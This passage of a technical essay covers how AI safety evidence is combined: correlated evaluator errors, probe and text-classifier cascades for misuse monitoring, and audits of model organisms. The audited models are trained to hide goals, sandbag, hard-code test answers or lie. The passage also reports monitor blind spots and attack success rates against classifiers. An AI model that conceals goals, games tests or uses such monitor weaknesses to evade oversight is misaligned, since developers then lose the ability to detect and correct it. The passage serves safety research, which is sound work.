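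FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the rest is the overlap that correlation adds. The equation is the definition of correlation rearranged. The error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two evaluators cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, and they must share some if their error rates add up to more than 100%. Evaluators with error rates of 10% and 5% would wrongly agree on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but could wrongly agree on as many as 5%, which is ten times as often. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which rate applies.

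Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets that included factual statements, common misconceptions and film reviews. They asked each model whether each claim was true, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its text answer. They also trained probes on the activations of each model's final layer. This gave 498 combinations, each of two models and one dataset.

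Taken at face value, the text answers led both models to accept 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models answered "yes" too readily. For a fairer comparison, the researchers raised the threshold until the text answers accepted claims as often as the probes did:

| Evaluators | False claims that both accept | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
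| Text answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 0.28 |

Probes cut false agreement by 4.2 percentage points compared with text answers, and 3.9 of those points came from a fall in the agreement expected by chance. Probes did better because each one made fewer errors, but the errors of two probes were at least as correlated as those of two text answers. A second type of probe, fitted by logistic regression, cut false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8%, although the part due to correlated errors rose slightly. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims and gave the text answers no such help.

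Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a drop of this size would reduce false agreement by roughly one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by measuring the errors two particular evaluators share than by checking who made the evaluators.

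### Proving shared errors without labels

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues find a minimum without them by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". An evaluator that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two evaluators each accept both, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs in which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

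Suppose two evaluators judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, checking for contradictions gives a minimum shared error rate of 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The other four errors can't be detected without labels, because an evaluator that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is as consistent as an evaluator that gets the answer right.

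After the adjustment for answering "yes" too often, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the errors shared by text answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of those shared by probes. It works worst on consistent evaluators, which developers would most want to use. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' text answers both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues also show that unlabelled verdicts can't give a better lower limit without an assumption about which claims are true. A developer could still run the check on two text classifiers by asking each whether a transcript is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless.

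The floor doesn't show which of the other agreed claims are wrong. One low-effort approach is to recheck the claims on which either probe's score was closest to its threshold. Among the 10% of agreed claims closest to a threshold, about 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. A detector trained to spot false agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen. It did no better with both models' activations than with one model's.

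All these results concern two different models judging fixed claims, so we can't assume that the correlation of 0.28 applies to a probe and an evaluation of the same model. Their errors might coincide less often because they use different kinds of evidence, or more often because one trait of the model, such as recognising a test, could affect both.

### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

Kohli could count shared errors because people had labelled every item. Without some outside information, no analysis of a panel's scores can detect an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof. Leaving aside fixed differences between judges, write judge j's score for a response as its true quality plus an error:

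scoreⱼ = q + eⱼ

If the true quality were q + h instead, and every judge's error were eⱼ − h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would every average, correlation or measure of disagreement calculated from them. So when three judges give a response 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, you can't tell from the scores alone whether they are almost right about a response that deserves 7 or overrating one that deserves 3.

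The shared part of the error is called common-mode error. If each judge's error consists of a shared part c and an independent individual part u, then for J judges

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

An error that all the judges share, c, does not affect how much they disagree. Only their individual errors, u, do. Suppose four judges have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2. Their disagreement is only 0.15, but the variance of their average error is 1.05. Another four judges, with no shared error and Var(u) = 2, have a disagreement of 1.5, ten times as much, yet their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.5.

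Shared error becomes more dangerous when a developer uses the scores to choose among many candidates. If a panel scores K responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the panel has probably overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that, under their assumptions, the panel overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. A company that tested many versions of a model and released the one that looked safest would face the same problem.

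To detect common-mode error, which all the judges share, a developer needs an anchor, a measure of the truth from outside the panel. It could be an exact check of a mathematical answer, a careful human label or a defect that researchers planted. Subtracting the anchor from every score leaves each judge's error, including the shared part. But if the anchor has random errors, they enter every subtraction and look exactly like an error the judges share. To avoid this, the developer can use two anchors with unrelated errors, estimate the judges' errors once with each, and multiply the two sets of estimates together. The anchors' own errors then cancel out on average.

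In simulations, this method recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002, however noisy the anchors were. Good anchors are harder to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models as anchors. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematical problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is very unlikely that both were good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts.

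An anchor can also share the judges' errors. If one team writes the evaluation and labels the probe's training data, a gap in its idea of harm could affect both, and the team could not find the gap by checking against its own labels. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) derives a way to estimate how much each anchor shares the judges' errors, using at least two judges and two anchors. The method assumes that all the shared error comes from a single factor. A panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers both failed a preliminary check of this assumption. The estimator has so far worked only in simulations.

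### The example with overlapping sources

The 13.9% in the running example assumes that all four sources are conditionally independent. The most likely overlaps are between the probe and the anomaly detector, which both read activations, and between the evaluation and the red team, which both test behaviour. In the extreme case, a result adds nothing once its partner's result is known, and its likelihood ratio becomes 1:

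| Results that add nothing | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of "unsafe" | Escalate above 7.7%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 13.9% | Yes |
| Anomaly alarm | 3.2 | 6.1% | No |
| Red team finding nothing | 12.6 | 20.5% | Yes |
| Both | 5.1 | 9.3% | Yes |

If the anomaly alarm only repeats the probe alarm, the probability drops to 6.1% and the company no longer escalates. If the red team's result also only repeats the clean evaluation, the probability rises to 9.3% and the company escalates. Double counting exaggerates whatever the sources agree on, so correcting for it can raise or lower the probability. A manager who looks for overlap only among the alarms will be biased towards releasing the model.

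Partial overlap is more realistic, and the formula for false agreement can handle it, since it applies to any two yes-or-no results. Among unsafe models, the probe raises an alarm 80% of the time and the anomaly detector 50% of the time, so both do so at a rate of 0.40 + 0.20ρ. Among safe models, the rates are 10% and 20%, and both raise alarms at a rate of 0.02 + 0.12ρ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the two alarms together. The same steps work for the two clean results. If ρ is the same within both pairs and for both kinds of model, and the pairs are independent of each other, the results are:

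| Correlation within each pair | Ratio for two alarms | Ratio for two clean results | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.39 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.42 | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 0.45 | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 0.48 | 7.4% |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.50 | 6.7% |

The decision changes at a correlation of about 0.26. Kohli's judges and the probes of Gorbett and colleagues were both more strongly correlated than that, although they were different kinds of source doing different tasks. The alarms lose value faster than the clean results because false alarms are rare, so even a weak correlation makes double false alarms much more common. At a correlation of 0.4, the two alarms together are weaker evidence than the probe alarm alone (which had a ratio of 8), because a safe model that has triggered the probe would also trigger the anomaly detector 68% of the time, compared with 60% for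 an unsafe one.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers often have to combine estimates without knowing how their errors are related. Two robots that exchange position estimates may each be relying partly on data that came from the other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent makes the result overconfident, and recommends covariance intersection instead. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the method calculates

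1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P · (w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the combined variance P as small as possible. With independent errors, the correct formula would be 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, which counts both estimates in full.

The reported variance P is never too small, whatever the correlation between the two errors, provided that P₁ and P₂ are not too small. In the worst case the errors have a correlation of 1, and the standard deviation of the combined error is P · (w/√P₁ + (1 − w)/√P₂). The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the square of the term in brackets is at most w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, which equals 1/P. The true variance is therefore at most P² × 1/P = P.

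Covariance intersection gives up some information to provide this guarantee. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, the formula for independent errors gives a combined variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1, so adding the second estimate doesn't reduce the variance. The method helps more when each estimate is precise where the other is imprecise. Suppose one robot's position estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another's has the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. If the errors were in fact independent, the combined variance would be 0.8.

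*State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that the method is optimal for two estimates whose correlation is unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck discuss a less conservative alternative in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*.

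A release decision depends on a probability rather than a position, but a closely related method works for probabilities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) links covariance intersection to log-linear pooling, the logarithmic pool used earlier to combine two reviewers' opinions. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes this kind of pooling as immune to double counting. If a team entered the same probe alarm four times, multiplying the likelihood ratios would give 8⁴ = 4,096 and a probability of 98.8%. A pool with equal weights raises each ratio to the power of one quarter before multiplying, so the combined ratio stays at 8 and the probability at the correct 14.0%.

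For the four results in the example, the same pool gives a combined ratio of 1.68 and a probability of 3.3%, so the company would not escalate. In engineering, being cautious means not claiming more precision than the data support. Here that keeps the probability close to the base rate, and a low base rate favours release. A developer who is more worried about missing an unsafe model could instead calculate the probability for each plausible pattern of overlap and act on the highest, which is 20.5% in the example. This would cause more false alarms.

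## Experiments that pair probes with text classifiers

The running example uses invented numbers because nobody has measured how often a probe, an evaluation and a red team are wrong about the same model. Single exchanges are easier to study than whole models because developers have thousands of labelled cases. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published tests of a probe working with a text classifier. Google DeepMind's pair screens for requests for help with cyber-attacks, and Anthropic's screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

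### Averaging and cascading

Engineers can run a probe and a text classifier on every exchange and average their scores in log odds, a method called the logarithmic pool. With equal weights, a probe score of 88% and a classifier score of 5% give a combined score of 38%. The system flags the exchange if the combined score exceeds its threshold.

The same pool gave far too low a probability for the four results in the running example, but the error matters less here. If both scores are accurate and the sources are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule adds their log likelihood ratios, and the equal average is half that sum plus a constant. Both methods therefore rank the exchanges in the same order. A threshold set on real data corrects for the difference in scale, so both methods lead to the same decisions, even though the 38% is not a trustworthy probability.

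A cascade saves money by running the text classifier only when the probe is unsure. It needs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- probe score at or below τ₁: treat the exchange as harmless
- probe score between τ₁ and τ₂: let the text classifier decide
- probe score at or above τ₂: treat the exchange as harmful

The text classifier does not receive inputs that the probe scores below τ₁. If the probe scores 5% of attacks below τ₁, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 95%, even with a perfect text classifier.

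Cascades are older than language models. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2001 object-detection system whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the negative cases. By 2025 researchers were using probes as that first layer. Anthropic found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, added almost no compute, and worked well as the first of two stages. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot exchanges whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. A blog post on the work, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, describes a cascade in which the researchers ran a language model on the cases where the probe was least certain and averaged its score with the probe's. This worked better than either the probe or the language model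 alone at various compute budgets, even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe.

They counted a case as uncertain if its score ranked close to the median. That can work on a test set where about half the cases are harmful. In real traffic, where perhaps one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is almost certainly harmless, so this rule would send the language model the wrong cases. Google's researchers instead chose the uncertain range by its effect on errors.

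### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and set the thresholds using short attacks and ordinary short prompts. They then tested on nine kinds of data, four of which appeared in neither training nor validation: very long harmless prompts, very long attacks, attacks using publicly known tricks (jailbreaks), and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Ordinary prompts appeared at every stage, but those in training came from one Google product and those in validation and testing from another. The validation prompts also excluded coding, while the test prompts were all coding prompts.

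To compare methods by one number, the researchers averaged the error rates with weights:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks on a set of attacks. These weights serve the same purpose as the base rate and the cost ratio in the running example. They reflect that attacks are rare and that a coding service is of little use if it keeps interrupting programmers.

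The selected probe scores the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. Its results, with those of two language models used as text classifiers, were:

| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
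| Conversations about security | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** |

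The probe performed nearly as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. It was much better than Flash at detecting known jailbreaks, but much worse at detecting attacks that unfold slowly or are hidden in a story. No method was best on every kind of input; another probe missed only 0.8% of known jailbreaks but flagged 44% of the very long harmless prompts.

The researchers combined the selected probe with Flash in a cascade, which had a lower error than either one alone. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash (an appendix puts the share closer to 3%). The paper plots the cascade's error but doesn't state its numerical value. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

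Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have achieved almost nothing. The expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%. The gain depends on choosing the right 8%. To find it, imagine starting with Flash deciding every case, then letting the probe take over the lowest-scoring cases one at a time and call them harmless. After k cases, the added error is

L(k) = sum over those k cases of (loss if the probe decides − loss if Flash decides)

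The algorithm does the same calculation starting from the highest-scoring cases, which the probe classifies as harmful, and working down. At each step it chooses the handover that adds the least error per call to Flash saved. At first, handovers reduce error as well as calls, because the probe is right about some cases that Flash gets wrong. They stop reducing error when the probe would do worse than Flash on the remaining cases.

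A developer with a fixed budget may need to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, much as Neyman and Pearson's test sometimes raises an alarm at random. The cascade with the lowest error doesn't need to randomise, which is an advantage because attackers facing a random rule can resubmit the same request until the random choice favours them.

The ranking of these methods is less certain than the precision of their scores implies. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. Another 100 runs might have produced a noticeably different best probe, and most of the error bars on the cost curve overlap. Some test sets were also small. The error rates for harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations, so the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ there by one conversation.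 The researchers also chose the cascade's best operating point using the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

The weights matter even more. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let through too many attacks. Under the original weights, the same probe design had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Changing the judgement of how bad a missed attack is therefore moved the probe from first of the three to last.

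Every method remained vulnerable to determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite forbidden requests to evade the monitor, and counted a success only if the reply was also at least as harmful as one from a Gemini without safety training. About 20% of first attempts worked, and 26% after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions. Letting the attacker learn from its failures over ten rounds worked no better than making ten fresh first attempts. This gives some support to treating automated attempts as independent, as the earlier estimate for 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra did. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts could succeed up to 89% of the time, though the average would be lower if some requests were harder than others.

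### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply. Red-teamers got past it by scattering a harmful request through a long harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in terms that looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together, so that it could catch harm that shows only in the connection between them. Serious failures fell from 18.7 to 8.9 per million red-team attempts, but the new classifier used 50% more compute.

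To reduce computation, Anthropic first put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe that reads all of the guarded model's layers. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe must score each token as the reply is generated. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the opening. Anthropic addressed this by averaging the probe's score, in log odds, over the latest 16 tokens and weighting each position's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is that average. This lets the probe call the opening harmless with almost no penalty, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

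The evidence that probes and text classifiers complement each other comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought weapons information. Anthropic set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which was nearly as good as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one a third of that size. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let substantially fewer attacks succeed than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers took more compute and helped less. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other, which is encouraging given the results on panels of near-identical judges.

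Anthropic chose the weights for each pair using its test data, although equal weights did almost as well. A more serious concern is that the probe and the text classifiers may share the blind spots of the process that produced their training data. A text classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the probe's training labels.

The final system uses a cascade and an average together. The probe screens every exchange, and any that score above a single threshold go to a Haiku-based classifier. With each score z in log odds, the system then calculates

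final score = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Unlike Google's cascade, this system never refuses an exchange because of the probe alone. A high probe score from the first stage still counts for slightly more than half of the final score in the second.

Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording what it would have refused. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it is not quite a false-positive rate.

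| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system, which adds a probe, uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. It flags a slightly larger share of traffic than the two systems before it.

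The gain in robustness is harder to establish. A serious failure was an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one such attack and none that answered all eight questions. But the cascade without a probe had five failures in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7. If failures arrived at random, a system only as robust as that cascade would have had one or none about 48% of the time.

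The comparison is also limited because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts working outside the reward programme eventually found attacks that got all eight questions answered under the cascade of two text classifiers. The main argument for the probe is therefore that it needs less compute, and the 7,000 recorded exchanges are the best evidence that it also improves detection.

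### Newer probes

Both January papers treat the probe as the weaker partner. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a probe that often beats the text classifier. It guards Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI, and carries a running memory from one token to the next. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, each containing a single request, action or explanation, where the January papers had labelled whole prompts or exchanges. They compared it with Kimi K3, a language model prompted to act as a text classifier, after setting each to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions:

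| Test | Reflection AI's probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless sessions from another coding dataset flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

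The probe's main advantage over the text classifier is finding where in a session the harm occurs. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether a session contains any harm. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe. A language model labelled both the training and test passages by working through a long series of questions about each one. The probe could learn that model's labelling patterns, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each passage.

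Alfano and colleagues did not test the probe and a text classifier together, and their separate results do not show how well the pair would do. The probe misses 5.9% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 misses 7.4%. Suppose a system flagged a session whenever either one raised an alarm. If their misses were independent, the system would miss only 0.4% of harmful sessions, but if Kimi K3 missed everything the probe missed, the system would still miss 5.9%. It could flag anywhere from 5.9% to 11.3% of harmless sessions.

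The team also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, the probe still missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these figures do not cover attacks designed to evade it.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long session because it scores more passages. Alfano and colleagues' test sessions averaged about 19 scored passages. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of passages at random would flag 17% of harmless sessions of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁹). The researchers first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's own work, because harmless examples of each have different scores. To limit false alarms across whole sessions, they then moved both thresholds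 together until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions raised an alarm.

A limit on false positives holds only for traffic like that used to set it. With the thresholds fixed, the probe flagged 0.56% of sessions in the outside coding dataset, 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions and 6.9% of harmless sessions from real use. On harmless sessions from two outside suppliers, it flagged 9.6% and about 19%, though the last figure comes from a small sample. A reviewer who used 5% as the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule could overstate the true rate by a factor of about nine or understate it by a factor of about four.

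The false-positive rate can be much higher on harmless text that resembles harmful text. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers that read activations on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. At thresholds that caught 95% of harmful cases in familiar data, the classifiers wrongly blocked between 79.6% and 100% of these harmless questions. The paper concludes that such activation scores detect broad risk but cannot account for context by themselves. This supports using a cascade, in which a probe flags risky subjects and a text classifier identifies what the user is asking for.

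Part of the weakness may come from how researchers use the model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and reads the activations at the end of that instruction. This improved detection on benchmarks that were not used to train the probes. Even an instruction with no real criterion improved the ranking of cases, while naming the actual categories, malicious and benign, helped most when few false alarms were allowed. The method makes a probe a little more like a text classifier, so it might make the errors of the two more alike. A developer who adopts it should measure again how much those errors overlap.

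### From misuse to a dangerous model

Misuse alarms are mostly evidence about users. Kramár and colleagues monitor only what people send to the model, so a model that secretly works against its developers would set off the same alarms as a safe one. Those alarms would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would not change the probability that the model is secretly working against its developers.

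Anthropic's system also reads the replies, which could reveal something about the model, but Anthropic trained it to recognise weapons information, so it would not flag an agent that quietly switched off a safeguard during a coding job. OpenAI applies a probe-first cascade to its own agents' conduct, which is more relevant to whether a model is dangerous. High recall on misuse does not carry over to that task, because a model might change its behaviour to avoid the monitor. Alfano and colleagues leave open the question of robustness to models that deliberately evade monitoring.

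A good misuse detector can still change a release decision, because it is one of the safeguards that a company can strengthen. Suppose half of the 13.9% in the running example comes from models that users could exploit, and half from models that act against their developers. A cascade that stopped every exploit would reduce the probability to 6.9%, which is below the 7.7% threshold for escalation. Screening users' requests more accurately would not reduce the remaining 6.9%, because all of it would come from models that act against their developers.

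## Experiments that audit models with planted defects

To judge a whole model, reviewers need to know how often their methods would find a real defect. They can test this directly on model organisms, which are models that researchers make unsafe on purpose. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or a bad habit and to deny it. Auditors who don't know what the first group planted then investigate the model with a chosen set of tools and report what they think is wrong.

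Researchers call these experiments auditing games. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring to get high scores, and to conceal that aim. Three teams discovered the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside another 2025 game, in which auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again.

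### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor instead of human ones, and had it audit 56 models rather than one. They made each model by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. The models often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers added two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind taught the model to imitate evasive replies, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions.

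The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each pairing of target model and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
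| Making the target continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

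The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Five other configurations, including the honesty adjustment, do use internals, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents with mild concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations with mild concealment, the rate changed by less than a percentage point. With strict concealment, it fell by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for demonstrations. On average, the four changes nearly cancel, which is why later work cites AuditBench as showing no benefit from internal tools. But a developer whose model resembled the first group would be wrong to leave them out.

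All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the auditor always has to submit ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures recall but not the false-positive rate, which is how often the same auditor would accuse a sound model, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both.

The value of a clean audit depends on the kind of defect. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents, mild concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations, strict concealment). The running example assumes that the red team misses 50% of unsafe models. If it missed them at the auditor's rate for the easiest group (48.7%), the final probability that the model is unsafe would barely change, at 13.6%. At the rate for the hardest group (77.8%), it would be 20.0%, because a clean report would be almost no evidence that the model is safe.

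### Having evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a gap between what a tool reveals and what the auditor learns from it. Part of the gap is due to neglect, as the auditor never tried raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the auditor could write the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

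Evidence could also distract the auditor. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Targets adjusted towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated those.

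In other cases the auditor had the right evidence but misread it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the actual defect, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries of another target explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, but the auditor interpreted this as flattery.

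Tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the feature tool, and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations.

Two of the behaviours suggest a better way to combine sources:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri |
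|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals by withholding information | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 |

A company could run both audits separately and pool the guesses. It would then find each behaviour at least as often as the better audit for that behaviour, which is about 94% of the time for one and 64% for the other, although someone would have to check twenty guesses instead of ten. Merging evidence late usually loses information, but here it would keep a distracting source from disrupting a good investigation.

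### Detecting lies about a hidden goal

The easiest audit is to ask the model whether it has a hidden goal. A model trained to conceal one will say no, so the answer is useful only with a detector that can tell a false denial from a true one. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether such detectors work. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. They surveyed seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so many of these models may not be lying by that definition.

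They therefore built 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some secretly assume the user is a woman, and some assume the user is a man. Others invent citations, promote themselves, or get maths questions wrong when asked in English. Each model states its secret in its written reasoning and denies it in its reply. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the researchers set tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending shows the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of these tasks when built from the older Qwen model and 78% when built from the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

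Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, first on models that had only been told to lie and then on the trained models. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers it did not flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
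| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
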